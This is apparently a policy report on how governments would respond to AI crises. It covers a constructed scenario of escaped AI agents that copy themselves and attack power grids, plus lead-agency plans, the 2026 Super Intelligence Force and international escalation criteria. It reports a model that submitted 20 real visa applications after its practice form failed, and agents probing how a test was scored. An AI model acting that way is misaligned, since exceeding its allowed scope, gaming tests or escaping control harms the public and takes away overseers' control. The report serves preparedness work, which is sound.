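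At 2 am in Washington (7 am in London, 3 pm in Beijing), the company cuts the region's connections to the outside world but leaves the machines running to preserve evidence. The attacks on the power companies stop within minutes. Seventy hospitals lose their patient records and switch to paper. Card payments fail in several states, but few people are shopping.

**3 am.** As the working day begins in Britain, the tax office and a large bank can't open their systems. British officials fear an attack and cut several government links to American networks as a precaution. One of those links was carrying logs that American investigators were using to look for copies of the agents in Britain.

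At 4 am, analysts in Beijing see that a large part of the American internet has disappeared. They might normally assume a fault, since Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a count of 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026. But they also know about the bombers on Guam, so they advise their leaders that Washington may be protecting important systems before an attack, and Chinese submarines leave port.

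At 6 am, American satellites detect the submarines. The Pentagon reassigns two of the five cyber teams searching for copies of the agents to watch Chinese military networks. An hour later, undiscovered copies in a Singapore data centre resume the attacks on the power companies.

**8 am.** Americans on their way to work can't buy petrol by card, and some queue for cash.

**At 10 am**, the company has isolated the suspicious machines and reconnects everyone else. So many customers return at once that the servers fail again. Microsoft had this problem in November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). Most services are not back until 9 pm, so an eight-hour shutdown has caused a 19-hour outage.

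Officials in all three countries made defensible decisions given what they knew. Britain's precaution hid some of the evidence, and China's caused the Pentagon to move people away from the search, though a telephone call might have prevented both effects.

### The same shutdown with notice

Suppose officials instead delay the shutdown until 5 am and use the three hours to warn the people it will affect.

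| Who gets notice | How long | What they can do with it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3 hours | Print medicine lists and call in staff | Thousands of people learn of the plan, and agents may read hospital email |
| Banks and payment companies | 3 hours | Switch to systems outside the region and fill cash machines | A leak could start a rush for cash, or someone could trade on the news |
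| Britain | 2 hours | Move urgent services and keep its links to American networks open | Britain learns sensitive details about weaknesses in the American grid |
| China | 30 minutes | Check the explanation before moving forces | China learns that Washington is distracted and which region matters |

The agents also get three more hours to attack the power companies or copy themselves elsewhere. Whether the notice is worth this risk depends mostly on the chance that they escape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sudden shutdown would cause a loss of 50 and a shutdown with notice a loss of 20. The extra three hours of attacks would add 10, and an escape another 100. If *p* is the added chance of escape, the expected loss with notice is 20 + 10 + 100*p*, which is below 50 if *p* is below 0.2. If officials think the agents are reading the hospitals' email, they may estimate *p* to be well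 above 0.2. They should then telephone the hospitals instead or give less notice.

The company can also make an escape less likely without disconnecting anyone. In the October 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't start new machines in Virginia for hours, while machines already running stayed healthy. The company could deliberately block new machines at 2 am, which would stop the agents from renting more in that region. It couldn't do this for long, because some cloud services regularly replace their own machines and would run short. The block also wouldn't stop agents from copying themselves to another company's computers.

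China might not believe the message. Washington could make it more credible by including details China could check, such as the time of the shutdown and a promise to take the bombers on Guam off alert. That would leave the United States less protected if China turned out to be responsible after all. Thirty minutes is also a short time for a message to reach a head of state, but more notice would give a guilty government time to move its agents.

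Even with notice, the company would have to solve the problem at 10 am by reconnecting customers in groups, starting with hospitals, and telling each group when its turn would come. AWS had no established procedure for part of its recovery in 2025, so a company that agreed to an emergency shutdown should also rehearse the restart.

### What to tell the public

Once Americans can't pay for petrol, the president has to address the public, and foreign governments will hear it too. Suppose the president announces that the government has shut down the region as a precaution and "cannot rule out" a foreign state. Americans may think a war has started. Investors may sell shares, allies may wonder whether Washington is about to ask for military help, and Beijing may take it as an accusation. A vaguer statement would alarm fewer people, but it wouldn't tell hospital patients whether to come in for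 treatment.

A series of outages in November 2026 showed how hard it is to reassure people without evidence. Microsoft's services failed on the 12th, American air traffic stopped for several hours on the 13th, and payments at JPMorgan Chase slowed on the 16th. Meanwhile, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), social media posts were predicting that a worldwide cyberattack on the 17th would empty bank accounts. When Apple and the NSA also had problems that day, many users connected the events.

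The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there was "98% certainty this isn't a cyberattack". According to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), a Republican senator replied that if it was all coincidence, it was the greatest in history. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) compared the repeated official denials to a man insisting unconvincingly that he is fine. Mullin may have been giving an honest estimate, and he usefully signalled to other governments that Washington wasn't about to retaliate. But he gave listeners no way to judge the estimate. Microsoft did better on 16 November, when it blamed a software bug from July, extra traffic from Teams and a temporary shortage of servers. Outside engineers could at least check whether that explanation made sense.

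In the constructed example, the president could say which services are down, what patients and customers should do, and when the next announcement will come. The statement doesn't have to name a suspect, although rival politicians may soon name one. Private messages to London and Beijing can add detail, but they shouldn't contradict the public statement, because a leak would then discredit both.

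Governments will also be tempted to protect their own reputations. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed the company behind FlowGPT, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. Shamir and colleagues write that the players also had no trustworthy way to check the company's account of the risks. A minister who can't check a reassuring claim by the company might repeat it and have to withdraw it a day later.

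Deciding what to ask civilians to do is even harder, as the Robot Insurgency players showed when they disagreed over destroying dangerous machines. Smith and colleagues report that the two groups that discussed public messages mainly wanted to prevent panic at first, and that they agreed the government would need effective messages whatever it asked of people.

The objection to smashing machines seems stronger, at least while people can safely unplug them or take out the batteries. People can use an unplugged robot again after the crisis, and investigators can examine it. A call to destroy machines would also have effects abroad, because many robots in the United States come from foreign factories. If the president told Americans to smash a Chinese-made delivery robot, the Chinese government might take it as a public accusation, and people in Canada might start smashing the same model.

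### Messages that agents can't block or fake

These warnings are useless if they don't arrive, or if an AI agent can send false ones. One Robot Insurgency group wanted trusted communications for this reason.

Ordinary outages already interfere with official communications. The Standard's *Microsoft 365 global outage disrupts services across 74 countries* (2026) reports that New Zealand's foreign ministry had trouble exchanging email with its missions abroad during Microsoft's November failure. The outage also stopped British police forces from receiving online crime reports. Switching apps may not help, because the new one may depend on the same cloud. DW reports that the October 2025 AWS outage also affected Signal, an encrypted messaging app popular with officials. A separate government network is safer but can fail too. The NSA's internal classified network went down on 17 November, during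 what the agency called routine maintenance.

Faked messages are another danger, because a false order to shut down a hospital network or a false apology to Beijing could do more harm than no message. In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

A digital signature can prevent much of this. The sender has a secret key, ideally on a small device that never connects to the internet. The device combines the key with the text of the message to produce a long number, the signature. Recipients check the number with a matching public key that they received before the crisis. If an agent changes even one word of the message, the check fails.

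A digital signature shows only that somebody used the right key, not that the sender was telling the truth or that nobody had stolen the device. An agent that controls the recipient's computer could also display a false message and a false confirmation that its signature is valid, so the recipient should check the signature on a separate device.

Simpler methods also help. A hospital manager who receives an order by telephone can hang up and call back on a number from a printed list, or ask for a code word that both sides agreed in person. An agent that controls the telephone network could redirect the call, but it would still need the code word. Radio is another backup if different agencies' sets work together. In a 2025 exercise series, Los Angeles tested how a cyberattack could affect radio compatibility, according to HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide*. Staff need to practise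 these checks, because a tired manager at 2 am will probably skip one that takes ten minutes.

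## Who leads the response, and by what plan

A hospital manager may receive two genuine orders that contradict each other. The FBI may want her to leave an infected server untouched so that investigators can copy its memory, while the health department wants patient records restored by morning. American plans for most kinds of emergency name a lead agency, which is in charge of one part of the response. But each plan was written for one kind of emergency, and an AI crisis could be several kinds at once.

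### One incident under four plans

Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test. They disable patient records at hospitals in Ohio and Ontario and alter orders at a firm that makes DNA for laboratories. Parcels containing parts of a dangerous virus then arrive in Boston and Rotterdam. Nobody has caught the virus, and nobody knows whether a person is directing the agents.

The first plan to apply would probably be Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) covers any cyber incident, whether the victim is a government agency or a company, and adds special arrangements for incidents that seriously affect national security or the economy. In those incidents, the FBI leads on the threat, the Department of Homeland Security on the affected systems, and the office of the director of national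 intelligence on intelligence, according to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*. In the example, the FBI would trace the agents, Homeland Security would use CISA to help the hospitals and the DNA firm secure their computers, and the intelligence director's office would look for signs that a foreign government was involved.

None of the three is in charge of the others. They meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response* describes as a coalition of federal agencies and private partners. If the FBI and CISA disagree about a server, they can discuss it there, but only the White House can resolve the dispute.

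The National Cyber Incident Response Plan fills in the details of PPD-41. CISA divides the plan's work into four lines of effort. Three correspond to the lead agencies named in PPD-41, and the fourth is the victim's own response.

The National Response Framework, the general plan for disasters, deals with an incident's effects on people. Under a 2003 presidential directive, the homeland security secretary coordinates the federal response to incidents inside the United States, while other departments lead on their own subjects, such as the health department on medical care. The same directive separates home from abroad by making the secretary of state responsible for coordinating with other countries.

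The fourth plan, the Biological Incident Annex, gives the health department the lead on protecting people from disease. The FBI leads the investigation if someone may have spread a disease on purpose. In the example, health officials could reasonably say there is no outbreak yet, and the FBI could say it has no suspect.

| Plan | Who would lead in the example | What it leaves open | Latest finished version |
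|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-41 | FBI for the agents, CISA for the computers, the intelligence director's office for intelligence | Who decides if they disagree; the virus parcels | 2016 |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan | The same three, and each victim for its own systems | The same | 2016 |
| National Response Framework | Homeland security secretary overall, health department for hospitals | Who finds and stops the agents | 2019 |
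| Biological Incident Annex | Health department for disease, FBI for a suspected crime | The computers | 2023 |

The plans allow for some overlap, and officials from the cyber group would normally work alongside those handling the disaster. Canadian officials would notice the confusion first. The FBI would call the Canadian police, CISA the Canadian cyber agency, the health department its Canadian counterpart, and the State Department the foreign ministry. If their accounts of the agents differed, Canadian officials would have to guess which one was the US government's position.

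The SolarWinds case offers some evidence of how PPD-41 works. In December 2020, after Russian spies had entered government networks through SolarWinds software, the three lead agencies formed a coordination group. The GAO later reported that agencies found the central forum useful but that sharing information was often slow and difficult. The spies stole information quietly over many months, but AI agents shutting down hospitals would leave agencies much less time to share what they knew.

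### How much of this is still in force

A presidential directive normally lasts until a president changes or cancels it, and presidents don't always publish such decisions. President Trump has not publicly cancelled PPD-41, and CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), a draft update, was still based on it. But some of the offices PPD-41 relies on have changed. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) puts the main policy group for cyber incidents under the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". Trump's national security adviser abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. Congress later created a national cyber director, who could claim to be the successor, but so could a cyber official on the NSC staff.

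The plan under the directive is out of date. The latest finished version dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. CISA's *New and Noteworthy An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) set a deadline of 15 January 2025 for comments on a new draft. A planning team drawn from 60 organisations was then to discuss final changes before the draft went through federal approval. CISA was still calling it a draft in August 2025 and doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

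The disaster and biological plans are newer but also uncertain. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of national preparedness and response policies, and it is unclear what will replace them. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but news reports in 2025 said it had almost no staff.

None of the four plans has a category for an AI system that misbehaves without damaging anything. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines one, the "control incident". As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the source of a control incident is an AI system that has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's limits. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the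 AI into acting. One event can be both kinds of incident, as the Hugging Face attack presumably was.

Anthropic disclosed a purer example that month. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so PPD-41 would barely apply, if at all. The new guidance sets up ways to share information about such events with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA, but companies still don't know which agency would lead the response.

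### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that the vice president and the defence secretary are also members, and that David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

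Most of what is known about the charter comes from news reports. Hindustan Times lists finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply among the subjects the Force will examine. The reported list covers a broad range of what an AI crisis could damage at home, but omits hospitals and communications. None of the four leaders runs a department that would treat patients, restore power or organise disaster relief.

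Another question in the charter is whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force will look at existing laws and possible steps for Congress, and develop ways to respond to advanced AI threats.

The Force has 120 days to send Trump its report. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which makes the report due about 12 February 2027. If they were counted from the announcement, it would be due on 1 February.

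At its first meeting that day, the Force created three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The Force also commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

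### Whether it could run a crisis

The Force's known job is to advise and coordinate. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes its task of developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Other officials would have to carry out those plans. No reported part of the charter lets Clayton order FEMA to send supplies or CISA to disconnect a network. Under PPD-41 his own office leads only on intelligence, so in a crisis he might have to coordinate three lead agencies while heading one of them.

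The Force has nevertheless begun to tell companies what to do. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls its response to the visa applications its first "action". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its models, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. The Force described reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force did not say how it would check compliance or punish a company that refused. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law. Anthropic had already reported the incident itself, so nobody tested whether the Force's instruction was binding.

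On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI. It will coordinate the department's AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That should make it easier for the group to reach the department in a crisis. However, the department's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law, and an agent that escaped by itself might involve none of them.

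On 12 November the Force discussed national standards for incident reports and ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble, but CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Force as "a group of advisers". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies agreed to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January. These steps may prevent some incidents, but the administration hasn't said publicly who would lead the response to a large one.

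Democrats have criticised the Force for other reasons. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection matters for crisis planning because the Force's mandate lasts only 120 days. If AI agents disabled a power grid in March 2027, the people who had just spent four months studying the problem might no longer have any official role. A president can set up such a group much faster than Congress can, and Trump could extend this one's mandate with a signature, but he or the next president could end it just as quickly.

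### Two health emergencies that began abroad

On 29 January 2020, a chartered plane brought 195 Americans from Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 was first detected, to an air base in California. The State Department had arranged the flight, and the health department (HHS) took responsibility for the passengers once they landed. Three parts of HHS were involved: the CDC, the preparedness office, and an agency that runs a programme for Americans who return from abroad in need of help.

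The GAO reviewed this operation in 2021. It found that the three had not clearly agreed who was in charge of evacuating and quarantining people, and that the resulting problems put passengers, staff and nearby communities at risk. When one passenger tried to leave the base, the local county issued the quarantine order because the federal government had not yet done so.

HHS looked after only about 1,100 people in this way over several weeks, and it knew each flight was coming. It had written plans for returning citizens and for pandemics, but its pandemic exercises had not included bringing people home from abroad, so its staff had never practised using the two sets of plans together. The GAO recommended that HHS clarify the roles and include such returns in future exercises. The disagreement was inside HHS, so a plan that only named HHS as the lead agency wouldn't have prevented the confusion.

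The Ebola outbreak of 2014 led the White House to try a single coordinator. On 30 September, a man who had travelled from Liberia became the first patient diagnosed in the United States, and two of his nurses in Dallas later caught the disease. On 17 October Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the response at home and abroad. Klain had no medical background and no power to command the departments, but he worked in the White House and everyone knew the president had chosen him.

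Actions at home and abroad did interfere with each other. A week after Klain's appointment, the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantine for medical workers returning from treating Ebola patients in West Africa. Federal officials feared the quarantines would discourage volunteers, which would prolong the epidemic and bring more infected travellers to the United States. Someone had to make that argument to the governors, and neither the American generals building treatment centres in Liberia nor the health officials in Dallas were well placed to do it.

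By early December, 35 American hospitals were ready to treat Ebola patients, up from a handful in September. Klain left in February 2015. His contribution to the improvement is hard to judge, since the CDC had begun to tighten its advice before he started. An independent panel that reviewed HHS's response in 2016 found that agencies had struggled with unclear roles despite having written plans. As coordinator, Klain helped with that problem, but he arrived more than two weeks after the first diagnosis and his office closed when he left. An AI agent could do most of its damage before a president had appointed a coordinator.

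### Britain's lead departments

Britain chooses a lead department for each kind of emergency in advance. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the Foreign Office on most crises abroad. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials from the affected departments meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), with the prime minister or the lead minister as chair. A permanent staff organises the meetings, but departments keep their own powers and carry out the decisions.

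The poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in March 2018 was a small crisis at home and abroad at once. The home secretary chaired COBR meetings on the investigation and public safety, and the environment department later led the cleanup of contaminated sites. The prime minister took the question of Russia to the National Security Council. Eight days after the attack, she told Parliament that Russia was probably responsible, and Britain then expelled 23 Russian diplomats. Like the United States, Britain used two committees, but the same small group of ministers and officials attended both, which made it easier to keep the statements to Salisbury residents and to Moscow consistent.

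Covid-19 was a harder test because the health department led the early response, but the main decisions soon concerned schools, borders, jobs and policing. In 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that lead departments were unsuitable for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It recommended abolishing the lead-department system of planning for such emergencies and giving the job to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Ministers agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office but kept lead departments.

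A department that knows it will lead has a reason to hire specialists and practise, whereas a central office responsible for every emergency may know little about any of them. But an AI crisis could easily become too big for one department to manage, as the pandemic did. In Britain the science and technology department would be a natural first choice to lead because it contains the AI Security Institute. The department would have little experience of keeping hospitals open, though, so the Cabinet Office would probably have to take over within a day or two.

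### Four ways to organise the leadership

A central point of contact is useful because so many agencies are involved. If 20 agencies all had to stay in touch with one another directly, they would need 190 links (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If one of them acted as a hub, they would need only 19.

The hub can become a bottleneck, though. Suppose 12 decisions reach it every day and it can settle eight. After a week, 28 are waiting, and a new one will wait three and a half days for an answer. If the hub then lets agencies settle half of the new decisions themselves, only six a day reach it, and it can clear the backlog at two a day. That would still take two weeks, so it is much better to delegate from the beginning. The hub must delegate at least a third of the decisions to stop the queue from growing, and more to cope with a bad day.

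Agencies can safely make decisions that are easy to reverse and affect only their own sector, such as moving patients between hospitals. The hub should keep decisions that could surprise another agency or country, such as disconnecting a data centre that a British bank uses, even if CISA considers that a technical matter.

The NSC staff could coordinate the response. They work for the president and already deal with both foreign and domestic agencies, so they could notice that a planned shutdown in Virginia would alarm Beijing. But there are few of them, especially after the administration cut their number sharply in 2025, and they would still have to follow other problems around the world. If they also took on operational work such as allocating generators, they would do it worse than FEMA and neglect their own work.

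A lead department has the people, money and legal powers that the NSC lacks, but it is hard to choose one before anyone knows the cause of the crisis. If hospital computers fail, the health department looks like the obvious leader, but CISA or the FBI looks more suitable once investigators trace the failure to an escaped AI agent. Changing leaders slows the response because the new department has to learn what the old one has promised. In March 2020 the White House moved the overall lead on Covid-19 from HHS to FEMA, which had never led the federal response to a pandemic.

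A single coordinator, such as Klain in 2014, can work across departments whatever the cause, and can tell the public and foreign governments the same thing. The job depends heavily on the president's support. If cabinet members learn that they can get the coordinator's decisions reversed by calling the president, they will stop bringing disputes to the coordinator. A president can reduce the delay in appointing a coordinator by naming the person, and a deputy, in advance.

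A standing joint cell would put people from perhaps eight or ten agencies in one office before any crisis. When one came, they would already know one another, have the right security clearances and be sharing information about smaller incidents. The closest recent example may be GOLD EAGLE, which the White House (2026) launched in July to help government and companies find and prioritise risks from software flaws. Its staff could be useful to a crisis command centre, though it isn't one itself. The main drawback of a joint cell is staffing, because agencies that are short of AI specialists will hesitate to send their best ones to an office that may go years without a disaster to handle.

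A cell and a coordinator would work better together than either would alone. The coordinator would have the cell as a staff on the first morning and could call a cabinet secretary on its behalf. The NSC would still prepare the few decisions that only the president can make, and departments would do most of the work. This arrangement adds another office to a crowded system, so it would help only if the president made clear which existing groups must defer to it. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend such an arrangement in its report, since its committee on reporting and response is already working on part of the problem.

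### Planning for a technology nobody understands yet

Wasil and colleagues made an early case for AI emergency plans in 2024, when escaped agents were still mostly hypothetical. They examined how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to each of their scenarios, and looked for gaps. Their call for clearer responsibilities has held up. Two years later, the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack have provided real cases, but it is still unsettled who leads the response.

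In 2025, CNAS proposed a working group, led jointly by the NSC and the White House science office, that would bring together people who understand AI and people who understand foreign governments. It seems better suited to preparing for a crisis than to running one, because two leaders with equal authority would need someone above them to settle urgent disagreements. But the group could choose a crisis coordinator and write the rules for handing over to that person.

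Predd and Chorev argue that the US government should plan for AI crises even though it can't predict which one will come. Military planners routinely write plans for wars that will probably never happen, partly to learn which ships, permissions and allies they would lack.

Detailed plans for an unfamiliar technology will be wrong, however, and can do harm if officials follow them too closely. Before 2020, American pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, and the United States was slow to recognise how often people without symptoms spread Covid-19. An AI plan written in 2024 might have assumed that agents would steal money or attack infrastructure, and it probably wouldn't have told anyone to look for hundreds of agents trying to find out how a test was scored.

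Defenders of planning can reply that roles and practice are useful even when a plan gets the details wrong. The attacks of September 2001 destroyed New York City's emergency operations centre. The city set up a new one on a Hudson River pier, where it had been preparing a bioterrorism drill for 12 September. The drill didn't involve aircraft, but the space was available and people already knew how to work together. Luck played a large part, but the pier would not have been ready if the city had never held drills.

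This suggests writing short plans that focus more on what officials will do than on what the AI will do. One page could name the coordinator and a deputy, list the decisions agencies may make alone, assign who calls each foreign government, and explain when the lead passes from one agency to another. Longer instructions could cover tasks that change little between crises, such as preserving logs or running a hospital with paper records. Officials would then need to revise only the technical parts as the models changed.

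Governments also have to fix the problems that drills reveal. From January to August 2019, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. A draft report that October described confusion among federal agencies about who was in charge. Three months later, the first evacuation flight from Wuhan landed in California.

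## Working with allies, rivals and international bodies

Four kinds of message to foreign governments matter most in the first hours of an AI crisis, and each carries risks.

| Message | Example | Risk to the sender | Risk to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | AI agents are altering orders at our ports, so check yours | Reveals a weakness and may invite blame | Disrupts its own ports over a false alarm |
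| Technical identifiers | Internet addresses, file fingerprints and account names that the agents use | Shows how the sender detects intruders | Finds nothing on the list and wrongly feels safe |
| Request to isolate a system | Disconnect these 40 servers in Frankfurt | Shows which foreign machines the sender is watching | Cuts off innocent customers on another government's word |
| Assurance | We are about to shut down a cloud region, and this is not preparation for an attack | Gives away its plans | Lowers its guard when the message may be a lie |

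Technical identifiers are the easiest information to share with allies, because cyber agencies already exchange them every day. The agencies label each message with a colour, from red (for the named recipients only) to clear (for anyone). Sending a list of these identifiers to a rival is harder. If the agents broke in through a flaw that the rival's spies also use, those spies would learn from the list that they should switch to another one.

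A request to isolate servers is the hardest kind for another government to grant. German officials asked to isolate 40 servers in Frankfurt, for example, can't easily tell whether the machines are running dangerous agents or ordinary business software, and a forged request would be an easy way to shut down a hospital. The sender can make it easier to agree by asking for something reversible, such as disconnecting the machines for 24 hours without wiping them, and by including evidence that German engineers can check.

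A message also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal took almost 36 hours to do so. A similar failure caused a nuclear alert in January 1995. Norway had told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket to study the northern lights, but the notice never reached Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his activated nuclear briefcase before concluding that the rocket was no threat.

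### When an incident should become international

Officials can't make these calls about every faulty chatbot, so they need escalation criteria, which are tests for when an incident should pass from national handling to international coordination. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight, arranged as a flowchart. The person assessing an incident works through the questions in order and reaches one of three answers: escalate, which calls for an international response; alert, which means sending other countries information or support; or take no international action.

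Gomez and colleagues considered adding to the list whether anyone intended the harm, but left it out because officials can rarely establish intent at the start and don't need it to judge whether other countries should be involved. International health rules similarly require countries to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. This approach is useful in an AI crisis because officials can issue a warning while investigators still disagree about who is responsible.

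Assessors first apply two entry tests. In the first, they judge whether an AI system helped cause the incident and how confident they are. Doubtful cases stay in while investigators look further. In the second, they check whether the system belongs to an excluded field, such as defence. Gomez and colleagues propose excluding no fields, so that the worst incidents stay visible. Yet when they tried the criteria on ten reported incidents, they set aside Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets because it was military, although it would have been the most severe case in the set. Defence ministries would probably insist on handling such cases themselves, but a military agent that escaped control could reach the same hospitals as a civilian one.

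The next step is a check for three immediate triggers. Any of them leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt:

- An AI has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help people do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer can't confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.

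Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, explain that there is little time to stop an international AI incident and that no single organisation can see the whole path to harm. A developer that noticed a theft but waited for confirmed harm would usually be acting only after a disaster had struck someone else.

If none of the triggers applies, the assessor looks for related incidents. Cases that share a model or another technical component count together if they happen within about 30 days of each other. The period is about 60 days for similar uses of different systems, and about 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The assessor then rates each kind of harm, such as injury or financial loss, on a five-level scale:

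1. Negligible: little or no noticeable effect.
2. Minor: limited and easy to put right.
3. Substantial: significant enough to need intervention.
4. Severe: serious and possibly lasting.
5. Catastrophic: widespread and possibly irreversible, including deaths, major infrastructure failure or large-scale social disruption.

An incident rated level 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation. Below level 4, confirmed harm in two or more countries also leads to escalation. So does harm in one country that is still spreading, if it could cross a border and stopping it requires action in another country. If it could cross a border but stopping it requires no foreign action, it leads to an alert, unless the harm is irreversible. The last two criteria cover permanent damage with consequences abroad and near misses that could happen elsewhere.

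In the trial, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The escalated incidents included a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, and less well for harm that builds up across thousands of users, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. That limitation matters less for a crisis that develops in a few hours. But the researchers chose and judged the cases themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have reached different conclusions.

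### Applying the criteria: a constructed incident

Suppose an American company sells an AI system that controls chemical dosing at 300 water plants in the United States, 40 in Portugal and 12 in Chile. The company runs the system for its American and Portuguese customers, but the Chilean plants run it on their own computers. While the company is gradually releasing an update, a plant in Ohio adds far too much chlorine and 60 people fall ill. The same thing happened in Arizona three weeks earlier, and 25 people fell ill.

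| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help cause the harm? | Probably, though an engineer in Ohio also replaced a valve that day | Continue |
| Is the field excluded? | No | Continue |
| Does an immediate trigger apply? | The company can stop the system in the United States and Portugal, but not in Chile | Open to dispute; assume no |
| Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, the same software failed within 30 days | Count all 85 patients together |
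| Is the harm at Level 4 or 5? | Most patients recover within days, so probably Level 3 | Continue |
| Has it harmed people in two countries? | No | Continue |
| Is it still spreading, and could it cross a border? | Yes, the Chilean plants have just installed the update | Continue |
| Does stopping it require action abroad? | Yes, in Chile | Escalate |

The answer depends on who controls the Chilean computers. If the company also ran the system in Chile, its own office could withdraw the update everywhere, and the criteria would require only an alert.

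Several answers depend on judgement. One patient with permanent lung damage might raise the harm to Level 4. The third immediate trigger is a bigger problem, because no developer can shut down a model that customers run on their own machines. Read literally, the trigger would send any incident involving a downloaded model straight to international level. It would make more sense to ask whether anyone can stop the system, which the Chilean engineers could do by dosing the water by hand.

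The question about harm in two countries also has no minimum severity. The case in which agents left data on a German wiki and on Polish websites might qualify for an international response, which seems excessive. Requiring at least Level 3 harm would exclude such cases.

Someone also has to supply the information for the table. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a danger first but have the least institutional incentive to report it. In this example, the Arizona and Ohio failures involve the same company, so it could spot the pattern. If they had involved two companies using the same underlying model, only a body that received reports from both could have spotted it.

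### The US–China incident channel

When an incident reaches a rival's networks, escalating it achieves little unless somebody there will respond. On 25 September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". A day later, China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

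According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use it. Agreeing on what counts as an incident matters more than agreeing on the term. The quoted announcements don't define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to answer calls. An American official might therefore expect a call about a stolen model, while a Chinese official might call only if someone had been hurt. The two sides could sensibly start by discussing the three immediate triggers.

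In November the United States and China still seemed to be setting up the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that they were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the next meeting between Trump and Xi was meant to advance the dialogue.

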